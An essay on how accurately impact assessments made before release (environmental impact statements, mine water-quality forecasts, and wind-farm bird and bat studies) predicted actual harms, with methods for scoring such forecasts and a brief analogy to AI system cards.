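# How well impact assessments made before release predicted the harms of past technologies

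## What these assessments are and how to score them

An impact assessment is a document that predicts the effects of a project or product, including its harms, before it goes ahead. Governments began to require these assessments around 1970, at first for public works such as dams and highways. People now also write them for databases, social programmes and consumer software, and AI laboratories publish something similar with their models. Many of the older projects have been running for decades, so researchers can compare some of the forecasts with what happened. These comparisons help us judge how far to trust a laboratory's predictions about its next model's effects on society.

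### Who writes them and who can act on them

Most later forms of impact assessment are modelled on the environmental impact statement (EIS), which the US Congress created in the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), signed on 1 January 1970. *Environmental Impact Assessment* (Ortolano and Shepherd, 1995) traces the law to a recognition in the late 1960s that some of the country's worst environmental problems came from government agencies whose missions gave them no reason to count the damage. As of March 2026, Title 42 of the U.S. Code (*The Public Health and Welfare*) requires the responsible federal official to attach a "detailed statement" to any proposal for a major federal action that would significantly affect the environment. The statement must cover the reasonably foreseeable effects, the harms that would be unavoidable if the project went ahead, and a reasonable range of alternatives,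 including doing nothing. Other agencies with relevant expertise comment on it, and the public can read it.

The agency that prepares the statement also makes the decision, and it may approve a project whose harms its own staff have described at length. The National Agricultural Law Center's *Supreme Court Clarifies Scope of NEPA Review* describes a 2025 ruling on a Utah railway in which the Supreme Court called NEPA purely procedural. Citizens can sue over a poor analysis but not over a bad outcome. The ruling also made suing harder. According to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, the justices held 8–0 that courts owe agencies substantial deference over these statements, and that the board which approved the railway did not have to study upstream and downstream projects separate from it in time or place. Geman (2026), in *President Trump signs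 landmark infrastructure permitting bill*, reports that on 3 December 2026 President Trump signed a permitting law with new limits on litigation and on the scope and length of NEPA reviews. A substitute text for that bill, the U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), describes the product of the procedure as "an informational document". When forecasts are compared with what happened, a harm that came about through a separate project still counts as unpredicted, even if the agency had no legal duty to look for it.

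A social impact assessment covers how a project affects the way people live, work and get on with one another. The term dates from the early 1970s and the Interior Department's work on an environmental impact statement (EIS) for the Trans-Alaska pipeline, according to the Interorganizational Committee on Guidelines and Principles for Social Impact Assessment (1994), a group of social scientists who wrote guidelines for US agencies. In the US, the assessment is the social part of an EIS, and the agency in charge of the EIS is the one that can act on it. Elsewhere the sponsor may be a multinational company, an aid agency or the affected community itself (Vanclay, 2003, *International Principles For Social Impact Assessment*), and the power to act varies with the sponsor. Vanclay's definition also includes monitoring and managing the consequences once a project is under way, so prediction is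 only part of the job.

Technology assessment examines a whole class of technology instead of a single project. The US Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment from 1972 to 1995, and its staff wrote reports for congressional committees. Congress could legislate based on a report, but developers did not need the office's approval.

Clarke (2009), in *Privacy impact assessment*, names technology assessment and the EIS as the two main ancestors of the privacy impact assessment (PIA), which took shape between 1995 and 2005. In a PIA, an organisation assesses how a system it is planning or developing will affect people's privacy. Clarke distinguishes this from an audit, which examines a system already in use, and from a compliance check, which tests only whether the system is legal. EU and UK law require a version of the PIA, the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), before an organisation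 processes personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk. If the risk would stay high despite the planned safeguards, the organisation must consult the data protection regulator, who can forbid the processing. NEPA gives no outsider a comparable power to stop a project.

Companies also write internal risk memos, which have no fixed form. An employee or research team describes what might go wrong with a product or a planned change to it, and executives decide what to do. Outsiders usually learn of the memo only through a leak or a lawsuit. A system card is a public report in which an AI lab describes its tests of a model, the risks it expects and the safeguards. The lab's staff write it, sometimes with material from outside testers. Management can delay the release or add safeguards in response to the test results, but the public normally gets the card on the day the model comes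 out.

### Scoring a forecast of harm

Scoring starts with a testable prediction, one specific enough that later data could show it to be wrong. For a new urban highway, "Noise at the nearest houses will rise by no more than five decibels in the first year" is testable, since anyone with a meter can check it. "Some increase in noise may occur" is too vague to test because it fits almost any meter reading.

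Once the predictions are testable, a scorer can sort the results into hits, misses and false alarms. A hit is a harm that the assessors predicted and that occurred, a miss is a harm that occurred but that they didn't predict, and a false alarm is a predicted harm that didn't occur. Suppose a list contains 100 possible harms from a product, and the assessors warn of 20 of them. Ten of the 100 occur, including six that the assessors warned of.

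| | Harm occurred | Harm did not occur | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessors warned | 6 (hits) | 14 (false alarms) | 20 |
| Assessors did not warn | 4 (misses) | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The hit rate is 6 out of 10, or 60%. The share of warnings that came true is 6 out of 20, or 30%. The assessors also warned of 14 of the 90 harms that never occurred, a false alarm rate of about 16%. The 60% and 30% figures are both correct, so someone can make the assessors look good or bad by choosing which one to quote.

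Neither figure means much without a comparison. Twenty warnings chosen at random would have caught two of the ten harms on average, so the assessors' six hits were three times what chance would produce. If they had warned of all 100 possible harms, their hit rate would have been 100%, but the warnings wouldn't have distinguished the harms that would occur from those that wouldn't. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. The assessors were right about 82 of the 100 items (six hits and 76 correct decisions not to warn), while someone who never warned of anything would have been right about 90.

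Warnings are also less likely to come true when harms are rarer. If the list grew to 1,000 possible harms, of which ten still occurred, equally discerning assessors would again catch six. But they would also falsely warn of about 154 (16%) of the 990 harms that never happened, so fewer than 4% of their warnings would come true. Forecasters of rare disasters will therefore look like alarmists even when they are good at their work. Whether so many false alarms are a fault depends on the costs of the harm and the safeguard. If a safeguard reliably prevents the harm, a warning with a 30% chance of being right is worth acting on whenever the harm would cost more than about three and a third times as much as the safeguard.

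The scoring so far covers only whether the assessors named the harm. Whether they estimated its size correctly and whether they ranked risky cases above safe ones need to be scored separately. For example, an agency that overstates the noise from every highway by ten decibels still ranks the highways correctly. That ranking may be enough for choosing among alternative routes, which is much of what an EIS is for, but deciding how high to build a noise barrier requires accurate noise levels.

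Assessments can also be scored on how well they rank harms that occurred above harms that did not. The invented case has 900 possible pairs of one harm that occurred and one that did not. The assessors warned of only the harm that occurred in 456 pairs, warned of only the other harm in 56, and treated the two alike in 388. If a tie counts as half, they score 72%, compared with 50% for guessing. Assessors who gave each harm a probability would leave fewer ties and allow a finer score.

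The size of an impact is hard to score because a measurement taken after a project may include changes that would have happened anyway. The Interorganizational Committee defined a forecast impact as the difference between the future with the project and the future without it, and nobody can observe both. If rents in a town rise by a fifth after a mine opens, the scorer needs to know how rents changed in similar towns that had no mine. The committee recommended a similar comparison for making the forecast. It advised assessors to study a community where a similar project had already gone ahead, apply the findings to the new project, and later compare the forecast with the outcome.

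### Three obstacles

The most common problem is vague wording. Ortolano and Shepherd cite surveys of assessment methods which found that specialists often rely on professional judgment and that many of their predictions are too vague to validate. When specialists use mathematical models, they often don't state the assumptions, so a later reader cannot trace an error to its source. A scorer can discard the vague predictions, but then the score covers only the effects that assessors were willing to predict precisely, which may well be the easy ones. Reading the vague predictions generously inflates the score, because a warning that a product "may affect wellbeing" will come true somewhere.

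A self-defeating forecast is a warning that looks wrong afterwards because people acted on it. If five of the 14 false alarms in the table were about harms that would have occurred without the company's precautions, then 11 of the 20 warnings were sound, not six, and the table wrongly counts those five as errors. Ortolano and Shepherd describe an extreme case from Taiwan, where a proposed dam on the Liwu River would have destroyed a treasured landscape. Opponents ridiculed the first assessment for putting a numerical rating on the loss of scenery. After a second, independent assessment and a review of the economics, the authorities halted the project and made the area a national park. Because the dam was never built, no one can check what either assessment predicted it would do to the valley.

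Planned safeguards also make forecasts harder to score. Assessors often give a forecast with mitigation, which predicts the harm that will remain if the measures meant to prevent or reduce it (mitigation) work. If the harm turns out worse than forecast, the assessors may have misjudged it, or the developer may never have installed the safeguards. According to Ortolano and Shepherd, few assessment programmes required developers to carry out the mitigation they had proposed, and few researchers had checked systematically whether they did. A scorer who doesn't know whether the safeguards were installed can record that the forecast failed but can't explain why it did.

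The last obstacle is selection on the outcome, which means studying only cases where harm occurred. In the invented case, a historian who opens only the files on the ten harms will find that the assessors warned of six, but will miss the 14 false alarms in the other 90 files. If a journalist writes only about the harms for which an old warning has surfaced, readers will see six warnings that were all right, though only 30% of all the warnings were. Cases gathered in this way can still prove that somebody inside a company foresaw a particular harm, which may be what a court wants to know, but they cannot show how often such warnings are right.

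### The Collingridge dilemma

Even a perfect scoring method would not solve the problem of timing. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can change a technology cheaply while it is young, but they cannot yet see what its effects will be. By the time the effects are visible, the technology has become part of the economy and daily life, and changing it is slow and expensive. Assessments before release are made at the early stage, when there is the least evidence, so on Collingridge's account we should expect them to predict poorly.

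In practice, even an assessment made before a project is finished can come too late to influence it. Ortolano and Shepherd found that agencies often carry out environmental assessments after the important decisions, and in some cases after construction has begun. By then assessors can no longer move the project, even though they cannot yet observe the effects it will have once finished.

One reply to the dilemma is that an assessment may improve a design even when its predictions are poor. On this view, its main effect is on the people who write it. An engineer who has to describe what a road will do to a wetland may move the road, whether or not the description would have proved accurate. Clarke argues similarly about privacy, treating what the organisation learns and how it adapts the design as more important than the carefully worded statement at the end. Ortolano and Shepherd's survey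 of environmental practice gives the reply some support. The most common benefit they found in the case studies was a proposal for mitigation, such as dropping a damaging element, scaling a project down, or repairing the damage later. A Dutch evaluation they cite also found that sponsors had withdrawn unsound projects and chosen better sites. They add that the prospect of a review may deter a sponsor from proposing something destructive, an effect that leaves hardly any trace in the record.

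The supporting evidence is limited and consists mostly of case studies. Ortolano and Shepherd themselves complain that most of the money went into producing assessments and very little into finding out what they achieved. Suggested mitigation, such as protecting a wetland, may also never have been carried out, since people seldom checked whether developers followed through.

The reply is also a better defense of some errors than of others. An engineer who notices that a road would put a wetland at risk can move the road, even if the estimate of how many birds would have left is badly wrong. Errors of size may therefore do little damage to the design. But if the assessment misses a harm entirely, no one will redesign the product to prevent it.

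## Audits of environmental impact statements

Environmental impact statements go back far enough, and there are enough of them, for researchers to estimate how often assessors misjudge the size of a harm and how often they miss one. Since the 1980s, several researchers have checked the original predictions for finished projects one by one. These audits do not choose cases by how they turned out, but they cover only projects that went ahead.

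### What counted as accurate in the US and the UK

An American audit published in 1987 covered 239 forecast impacts from 29 statements, a representative cross-section of US practice. The auditors found relatively few inaccurate forecasts, and even fewer impacts that the statements had not anticipated. But only 30% of the impacts, about 72, came close to the forecast without qualification. The auditors rated almost as many forecasts accurate mainly because the wording was so vague that almost any outcome would fit. Since few forecasts clearly failed, the remaining 40% or so must include many intermediate cases.

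The success rate in the American results therefore depends on how vague forecasts are counted. It is 30% if only the close forecasts count as successes, and nearly 60% if the vague ones do too. Excluding the vague forecasts from the total, which the auditors did not do, would give a little over 40%. The auditors cautioned that imprecise forecasts and patchy data limited all their findings.

Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000), in *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, used site visits, interviews and documents to follow up 865 predictions from 28 UK projects that had received planning permission. They could check 488 of the predictions (56%), and judged 383 of these accurate or nearly accurate and 105 inaccurate. They found only six impacts that the statements had not predicted.

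In this audit, 383 of the 865 predictions were accurate or nearly so. That is 79% of the predictions that could be checked, but 44% of the total. Another 12% were inaccurate, and the remaining 44% could not be checked. The overall success rate could therefore be anywhere from 44%, if none of the uncheckable predictions came true, to 88%, if all of them did.

Wood and colleagues say they could not check the other 377 mainly because data were missing, the wording was vague or ambiguous, or the audit came at the wrong time. An auditor cannot measure construction dust years after the work ends, or an effect that will take decades to appear.

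Follow-up data are missing partly for lack of money. Ann Joyner, an environmental planner at a Canadian consultancy, said in *Who's Assessing the Assessments?* (Canadian Consulting Engineer, 2000) that most projects give consultants no funds for follow-up. Planners in her field use formulas to set the distance between waste sites and homes, allowing for noise, dust and traffic, but seldom check later whether residents were affected as predicted. Paul McDonald, then president of the Ontario Association for Impact Assessment, told the magazine that monitoring was adequate in some cases, particularly where a permit or regulation required it.

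When regulation determines what gets monitored, the predictions that can be checked tend to be about effects regulators already measure, which assessors have the most practice predicting. The 79% figure may therefore overstate the accuracy of the predictions that nobody could test.

Vague wording is easier to fix than missing data, but assessors have a reason to keep it, since they can be embarrassed when a specific number proves wrong. "Forecasting Environmental Impacts: Better Quantitative and Wrong than Qualitative and Untestable!", by Peter Duinker, appeared among the papers from a 1985 conference in Banff, which Environment Canada published as *Audit and Evaluation in Environmental Assessment and Management* (1987). The title fairly summarizes what an auditor would want, because when a numerical forecast fails, the next assessor can see by how much and adjust the method.

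### Buckley's 44%

The Australian researcher Ralf Buckley published a national audit in 1991 that covered only quantified, testable predictions. Their mean accuracy was 44%, with a standard error of 5 percentage points. This matches the British 44% only by coincidence, because Buckley averaged how close the predictions came, while the British figure is the share of predictions that an auditor judged right or nearly right.

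Buckley's score is best read as the smaller of the predicted and measured values divided by the larger. If an assessor predicts 20 units of dust at the nearest house, the score is 40% whether the meter later shows 50 units or 8. A perfect prediction scores 100%, and one that is wrong by a factor of a hundred scores 1%. Canadian Consulting Engineer reports that a few of his cases scored below 1%.

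The same article wrongly calls the average worse than a coin flip. A coin flip is right half the time only when there are two possible answers, and a forecast of dust levels could have been any number. A prediction that scores 44% is wrong by a factor of about 2.3, which may be poor or adequate depending on the decision it was meant to inform.

Buckley also found that mean accuracy was 33% for predictions where the impact proved worse than forecast and 53% for the rest. For a single prediction in the first group, a score of 33% means that the impact was three times as large as forecast. The overall mean was 44%, so assessors must have underestimated the impact in a little under half of the predictions, but their errors tended to be larger when they did.

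But part of that gap comes from how the predictions were grouped. Exact predictions score 100% and are counted with the impacts that were no worse than expected, so they raise the 53% figure but not the 33%. A fairer comparison would leave them out and compare underestimates with overestimates. This would narrow the gap, though perhaps not by much if few predictions were exact.

Accounts of Buckley's sample differ. Canadian Consulting Engineer reports 181 environmental impact statements, a figure taken from a 1995 paper by the ecologist Joanna Treweek. But 181 cannot be the number of scores behind the average, because the standard error of 5 points is too large. Scores between 0 and 100 with a mean of 44 have a standard deviation of at most about 50 points. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of scores, so a standard error of 5 implies at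 most about 100 scores, or 120 if the 5 was rounded up from 4.5. A more ordinary standard deviation of 30 points would imply only 36 scores.

If Buckley did review 181 statements, at least a third of them contributed nothing to the average. This fits the British experience, in which many predictions could not be checked. *Scientific quality of tourism environmental impact assessment* (Warnken and Buckley, 1998) is a separate, later study with a similar number of cases. It used the documents for 170 Australian tourism developments to examine the scientific basis of their assessments.

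### Working back from the impacts

An auditor can find the share of actual impacts that were predicted only by starting from the impacts that occurred, and none of the percentages above measures that share. Morrison-Saunders (1996), in *EIA auditing to determine environmental management performance*, started from actual impacts for six projects in Western Australia and also checked the predictions in the usual way. He recorded 340 predictions and 75 actual impacts. The assessors had predicted 57% of the impacts accurately and 29% inaccurately. The other 14%, about ten impacts, were unexpected.

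The ten surprises in the Western Australian audit equal 3% of its 340 predictions but 13% of its 75 impacts. The six surprises in the British audit equal under 1% of its 865 predictions, but many of those predictions may have concerned effects that never occurred. If the British projects had as many impacts per prediction as the Western Australian ones, there would have been about 190 impacts, and six would be roughly 3% of them. On this crude calculation the British assessors still look good, though less remarkable than they do from the raw count.

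Correct predictions of no impact can inflate an audit's score, just as correct decisions not to warn inflate overall accuracy. Morrison-Saunders points out that such successes provide little information about what happened to the environment. He adds that assessors could correctly predict many minor, reversible effects, mishandle one major, irreversible effect, and still score highly in an audit.

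His figures also give a rare estimate of how many warnings led to action that prevented the predicted harm. For 44% of the predictions, no impact occurred, and he credited management action with preventing it in about a third of these cases (14% of all predictions). For another 18% of the predictions, there was too little monitoring to show whether an impact had occurred.

One of the prevented harms was the smell of hydrogen sulphide from a plant that processed mineral sands. The plant was built in two stages, and soon after the first stage opened it gave off the gas because the pollution control equipment worked worse than expected. Two years later the company proposed to double the plant's capacity. It promised to install better equipment on the new stage and upgrade the old one, and predicted that total emissions would fall. The audit found only an occasional complaint about odour.

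In another of the projects, the prediction was wrong but still useful. Lampreys, which swim up from the sea to spawn, had to get past a new seven-metre dam. The assessors predicted that they would travel overland around it, given suitable vegetation beside the wall. The finished wall and its landscaping were unsuitable, and the migration failed. The managers saw this because the assessment had raised the question of whether lampreys could get past the dam, and they were watching. They filled the cracks, smoothed the sharp corners and put up mesh to guide the lampreys, and later monitoring showed that the changes had worked.

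The lamprey case was fairly typical of these projects. Managers responded to 28 of the 31 impacts that called for a response, including 18 that the assessors had predicted wrongly or not at all. Developers also carried out 92% of the 284 management actions as planned. These results suggest that an assessment can do good even when its predictions are poor, and that a missed harm need not be a disaster if somebody is monitoring the site. But the results were preliminary and came from six projects, and the response rate doesn't apply to unmonitored sites.

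### Why the results seem to disagree

Much of the apparent disagreement disappears once the percentages are set beside what they measure.

| Audit | What the figure measures | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| US, 1987 | Share of audited impacts unqualifiedly close to the forecast | 30% |
| Buckley, 1991 | Average closeness of quantified, testable predictions | 44% |
| Morrison-Saunders | Share of actual impacts that were predicted accurately | 57% |
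| Wood and colleagues | Share of checkable predictions that were accurate or nearly so | 79% |
| Wood and colleagues | Share of all predictions shown to be accurate or nearly so | 44% |

The tolerance an auditor allows can by itself account for a large difference between audit results. Suppose the actual impact is half the predicted size for eight of ten numerical forecasts and five times the predicted size for the other two. An auditor who accepts anything within a factor of two will call eight of the ten accurate, a success rate of 80%. On the ratio score, eight forecasts get 50% and two get 20%, for an average of 44%. The same forecasts can therefore produce figures close to both the British and the Australian results.

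The British auditors may not have been that lenient, but they had a "nearly accurate" category, and the 79% depends heavily on how broad it was.

Direction is also easier to predict than size. An auditor can reasonably mark "Traffic on the access road will increase" as accurate whether traffic rises by 2% or 200%. Buckley's audit excluded such forecasts because they contain no number. An audit that includes them will usually report higher accuracy, even if the assessors are no more skilled.

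Forecasts may also be more accurate for routine effects than for novel ones. Assessors have formulas for noise and dust because many earlier projects produced them, but they have no such experience with a new process or an unfamiliar ecosystem. At the mineral sands plant, the equipment's poor performance in the first stage came as a surprise, but after two years of operation the company could predict the second stage's emissions well enough. An audit of mostly ordinary planning projects should therefore find better forecasts than an audit of mostly first attempts. None of the published totals separates routine effects from novel ones, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

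### Were most predictions close and surprises few?

The two audits showed few predictions to be wrong, but they do not show that most were close. In the American audit, fewer than a third of the impacts were close to the forecast without qualification. In the British one, the auditors could confirm fewer than half of all the predictions, even counting near misses. Few predictions being shown wrong is weak evidence of accuracy, because an error is hard to demonstrate when the forecast is vague or the site is unmonitored.

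Unpredicted impacts were uncommon in all three audits that counted them. EIANZ, the professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, draws a similar conclusion from the literature. It finds that assessors rarely miss an impact entirely but often overestimate or underestimate impacts.

Audits may still undercount the effects that assessments failed to predict, because developers generally monitor the effects that were predicted, and auditors rely heavily on that monitoring. An effect that nobody thought of is likely to go unmeasured and unrecorded. The British auditors used site visits and interviews, which will catch conspicuous effects but are less likely to catch a slow decline in an insect population or damage that appears forty years later.

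Audits that check predictions one at a time can miss serious harms that an assessment never mentioned. In the Banff papers that Environment Canada published, Larry Thompson and Wayne Wetzel describe the Pacific Railroad Surveys of 1853–55, in which the US government compared routes for a transcontinental railway. The surveyors reported on gradients, mountain passes, tunnelling, fuel, snow and cost, but never mentioned what a railway might do to the bison, which came close to extinction after the line was built. An auditor who checked only the surveys' predictions could still have rated them excellent. The comparison is a little unfair, since nobody had asked the surveyors to consider wildlife and the case is memorable because the outcome was so bad.

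### The quality of more recent statements

The projects in these audits date from the twentieth century, and practice may have improved since. *Scientific shortcomings in environmental impact statements internationally* (Singh, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) examined 68 statements from British Columbia, California, Veracruz, Brazil, England and Wales, Queensland and New Zealand, most begun between 2012 and 2015. It studied how the assessors reached their conclusions and how much support their forecasts had. It did not compare the forecasts with outcomes, so it cannot show whether forecasts have become more accurate.

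The central judgement in a statement is usually whether an impact is "significant", meaning roughly that it would change the environment substantially. In all 68 statements, the assessors relied on professional judgement for most or all of these decisions. About half the statements used numerical thresholds for some impacts, often without explaining the choice, and 69% did not clearly describe the criteria for significance. Singh and colleagues object that readers cannot follow the reasoning, and that experts who work without a structured procedure are prone to overconfidence. They do not object to expert judgement itself.

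The treatment of mitigation is more worrying. In 19% of the statements, or about 13, the assessors rated the significance of impacts both before and after the planned safeguards. These statements contained 447 significant impacts with safeguards attached, and the assessors predicted that the safeguards would make 425 (95%) of them insignificant. Singh and colleagues found no statement in the sample that assessed both how well its safeguards would work and how uncertain that was. Some safeguards came with phrases such as "where feasible", which left it unclear whether anyone would install them.

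Decision-makers rely mostly on forecasts that include mitigation, and nearly all of those forecasts here depended on an assumption that the assessors had not tested. The Western Australian audit is somewhat encouraging, because developers there did what they had promised and often prevented the harm. But the pollution control equipment in the first stage of the mineral sands plant failed.

The statements were also weak on combined effects. Two projects that each take a tolerable amount of water from a river may together dry it out. Only 4% of the statements explicitly considered that impacts might amplify or offset one another, and only three of the 68 documented a model that traced an impact from its causes to the part of the environment it would affect. Time horizons could be short as well. Of nine mining statements, only one covered a period after closure as long as acid drainage is known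 to last. An audit within a few years of closure would also have missed later damage from the drainage.

The typical statement in the sample ended up with two significant impacts from the project itself and none from its combination with others. These numbers may be low because the assessment process discourages harmful projects before anyone writes a statement, leaving mostly benign ones, or because the methods are biased against finding significant harm. Singh and colleagues accept that they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right. The untested safeguards and the missing combined effects both support the second, but don't establish it. Somebody would have to visit the sites to find out how many of the 425 impacts actually became insignificant.

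## Predictions against measurements at mines and wind farms

*Comparison of Predicted and Actual Water Quality at Hardrock Mines* (Kuipers, Maest and colleagues, 2006) checked forecasts that relied on safeguards at 25 large US metal mines against later measurements of nearby streams and groundwater. At 19 of the 25 (76%), mining had pushed pollution above water quality standards. The most common pollutants were heavy metals such as copper and lead (12 mines), arsenic and sulphate (11 each) and cyanide (10), which many gold mines use to extract the gold.

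### Forecasts with and without safeguards

Assessors often made two forecasts for a mine, one with the planned safeguards and one without.

| | Surface water | Groundwater |
|---|---|---|
| Mines where mining broke the standards | 15 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Of these, forecast low impact without safeguards | 4 of 15 | 2 of 13 |
| Of these, forecast low impact with safeguards | 11 of 15 | 10 of 13 |

The assessors didn't warn of surface pollution at all of the other 11 mines when they left out the safeguards. They rated the likely impact moderate or high at nine and gave no rating at three. (With the four low ratings, these add up to 16, so one of the published counts must be wrong.)

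Forecasts of mine pollution became less accurate when they took safeguards into account. Assessors first test rock samples, because some minerals turn rainwater acidic and the acid then dissolves metals. From these tests they judge how badly the mine would pollute without safeguards. They then lower the forecast, assuming that safeguards such as a liner under the waste, or a plan to mix acid-forming rock with rock that neutralises it, will work as designed. If the liner leaks, the actual pollution rises back towards the first forecast.

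Safeguards that work only somewhat less well than predicted can leave pollution above the permitted level. Suppose that without safeguards the water would carry five times the permitted level of arsenic. Safeguards that stop 90% of the arsenic would bring it down to half the permitted level, but safeguards that stop 70% would leave it at one and a half times that level. The table would count the second case as a failure, although the safeguards removed most of the arsenic. A failure in the table therefore means that safeguards did less than the assessors expected, but they may still have prevented much of the pollution.

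The table also favours pessimistic forecasts, because it covers only mines that broke the standards and so leaves out false alarms. *Predicted Versus Actual Water Quality at Hardrock Mine Sites* (Maest, Kuipers and colleagues, 2006), a conference paper from the same project, gives individual ratings for 13 mines that lay close to surface water, or discharged into it, and had rock likely to pollute. Eleven of them broke surface water standards. Going by the highest rating in any of a mine's assessments, assessors had warned of at least a moderate impact at nine of the 11 when they left out the safeguards, and at three when they included them. The forecasts without safeguards also gave a false alarm at one of the two mines that met the standards, the Flambeau mine in Wisconsin. Leaving out the safeguards thus caught six more polluting mines and added one false alarm, though two clean mines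 are far too few to estimate a false alarm rate.

Two of the three warnings that took safeguards into account came only in later assessments, for Thompson Creek in Idaho and Zortman and Landusky in Montana. The companies had based their safeguards on the original assessments, which predicted little effect on surface water. An underestimate at the start can therefore lead a company to plan for a milder problem than the one it has.

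### Why nearly every mine forecast compliance

Kuipers and colleagues point out that, with few exceptions, an agency could not have approved a mine if the assessment predicted that its water would break the standards. A company whose draft showed a problem could add safeguards to the plan until the forecast met the standards, or abandon the mine. Nearly all the assessments they reviewed predicted acceptable water once the safeguards were in place. A forecast that is the same for almost every mine can't help an agency tell a dangerous mine from a safe one.

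The clearest exception was the McLaughlin mine in California. Its assessors correctly predicted moderate effects on surface water and large effects on groundwater, even with safeguards. A regulatory exclusion shielded the mine from enforcement over groundwater at the site. The assessors may have been more candid because predicting harm carried less regulatory risk for the company, though a single mine is weak evidence for that.

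Approving only mines that are predicted to be clean would make forecasts look too optimistic even if assessors had no bias. If two mines are equally risky, and assessors overestimate the pollution from one and underestimate it from the other, the agency will approve only the second. Researchers who later test the water can then find only the underestimate.

### What went wrong at the mines

Kuipers and colleagues traced problems to the safeguards at 16 of the 25 mines, to poor rock testing at 11, and to mistakes about how water would move at six. Some mines had more than one type of problem. The safeguard problems included a leaking liner, a failed embankment or a spill of tailings (the finely ground waste from processing ore) at nine mines. At four, the company's attempts to mix or separate acid-forming rock didn't work. At three, the company had failed to identify the safeguards it needed,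 chosen inadequate ones or not installed them.

The errors about rock often came from samples that didn't represent what the miners later dug up. In some cases, assessors took the lack of acid in old underground workings as evidence that a new mine would be safe too. The errors about water included overestimating how much streams would dilute the pollution and underestimating the size of storms.

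Safeguards failed at more mines than rock testing did, but Kuipers and colleagues expected better rock testing to improve the forecasts most. They also wanted assessors to consider how likely each safeguard was to fail and to plan a backup. The same advice would apply to the safeguards on an AI model.

The 76% figure is not a reliable estimate for all 183 major US mines that the study identified. The researchers chose the 25 mines partly because data were available, and they say mines with known pollution tend to have more data. They deliberately included mines without notable impacts to balance this, but that doesn't make the sample representative. The gap between forecasts with and without safeguards is more reliable, because both forecasts cover the same mines. Earthworks, a group that campaigns against destructive mining, funded the study's publication with support from a foundation.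 Regulators and industry consultants commented on drafts, but the researchers couldn't get outside review of every mine.

Zanolli (2018), in *Track Record*, set out to cover every major hardrock mine in Montana that began production after 1980, and judged the water forecasts wrong at 11 of 12. This support is only partly independent, because Earthworks was one of the two groups that commissioned the work and Zanolli drew partly on the earlier study. For one mine, the assessment was unavailable, and she assumed it had predicted compliance because the mine had received a permit.

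Mining companies must post a bond to cover the cost of restoring the site, and an agency that expects little pollution has less reason to demand a large one. Zanolli also reports that the bond was too small at five of the 12 mines, and that state and federal agencies had spent about $50 million making up the difference.

### Birds counted and birds killed

Mine assessors mostly erred in one direction, which an agency could in principle correct for. The same kind of correction would not fix the forecasts for wind farms in southern Spain, where assessors barely predicted which approved farms would kill the most birds.

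*Weak relationship between risk assessment studies and recorded mortality in wind farms* (Ferrer, de Lucas and colleagues, 2012) covers 53 proposed wind farm sites near Tarifa, on a major migration route by the Strait of Gibraltar. In 1999 and 2000, observers spent more than 7,000 hours counting the birds that crossed these sites. The authorities rated each site using the counts, nearby nests and the presence of vulnerable species, and approved 20 of them. Developers built 252 turbines. Once the farms opened, searchers looked for carcasses every day and found 596 dead birds, including 138 griffon vultures.

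Neither of the assessments' two risk indexes predicted the deaths. The number of birds seen per hour explained only 0.04% of the variation between farms in deaths per turbine. Vulture sightings explained about 14% of the variation in vulture deaths, and the figure for kestrels was similar, but neither result was statistically significant.

The study covered only 20 farms, though, so it could easily have failed to detect that the forecasts were moderately useful. A standard calculation shows that the data rule out a strong relationship between birds counted and birds killed, but are compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.4, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

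The assessors had assumed that deaths rise in proportion to the number of birds seen at a site. This is not a reasonable assumption for large soaring birds, because they follow wind currents that depend on the shape of the land, rather than flying across a site at random. Deaths therefore also depend on whether the turbines stand in the birds' flight paths, and a site with few birds can have more collisions than a site with many.

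De Lucas, Janss and colleagues (2008) had already cast doubt on the assumption in *Collision Fatality of Raptors in Wind Farms*, where they found that deaths did not peak in the season with the most birds. Collisions were more common at taller turbines and on higher ground. Vultures were more likely to hit a turbine where they had little rising air to lift them, as on gentle slopes.

If the danger depends on where each turbine stands, a single rating for the whole farm leaves out the most useful information. Ferrer and colleagues found that the number of raptors (birds of prey) killed varied about twice as much between turbines on the same farm as between farms. The standard deviation was 213% of the average between turbines and 102% between farms.

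Some of the difference in deaths between turbines is due to chance. The searchers found 214 dead raptors, fewer than one per turbine, so equally dangerous turbines would still have had quite different totals. On a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a spread of about 108% between turbines, half of what the researchers measured. For vultures, chance would produce a spread of about 135%, and the measured spread was 151%, so the evidence that particular turbines were especially dangerous is weaker for vultures than for raptors overall.

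The assessors could not have rated individual turbines, because the plans did not yet show where the turbines would stand. Ferrer and colleagues recommend fixing the positions before the survey and then mapping flight paths around them, though they acknowledge that this would probably take more fieldwork.

*Avian mortality*, a trade press article by Deign, reports that local wind developers paid for the research. The findings favor developers, since they suggest that turbines could safely be built in some places that existing surveys rule out. Deign reports Ferrer's estimate that dealing with the deadliest turbines could cut bird strikes by 65%. The actual reduction might be smaller, because a turbine chosen for its unusually bad record will often kill fewer birds in the next period by chance.

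Later work on bats found a similar weakness in British assessments. Lintott, Richardson and colleagues (2016), in *Ecological impact assessments fail to reduce risk of bat casualties at wind farms*, obtained the assessments for 29 UK wind farms where they had searched for dead bats. In 18 of these, the assessors had either decided a bat survey was unnecessary or predicted no significant effect. Half of these 18 sites had casualties, ranging from one to 64 a month between July and October.

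The British assessors ranked the sites only slightly better than chance. The correlation between the rankings by predicted risk and by bat deaths was 0.36, on the border of statistical significance. Bats still died at sites where the assessors had flagged a risk and safeguards were in place, and one of these sites had the highest casualty rate of all. Lintott and colleagues had no comparison sites without safeguards, so they couldn't tell whether the safeguards had saved some bats.

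Bats may also be attracted to turbines, perhaps by insects or by the ultrasound that turbines emit. If so, a survey done before construction would miss the bats that arrive later, however long it lasted. Lintott and colleagues therefore put more weight on monitoring after construction. They point to automated systems in mainland Europe that slow or stop turbines based on the weather and bat activity at the finished site.

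### The sites nobody built

The 33 rejected sites in Spain leave a large gap in the evidence. Observers had counted an average of 46 birds an hour there, compared with 31 at the approved sites, and about twice as many raptors. If turbines at the rejected sites would have killed far more birds, the assessments succeeded in screening out the more harmful sites, but a study of only the approved sites could not show this.

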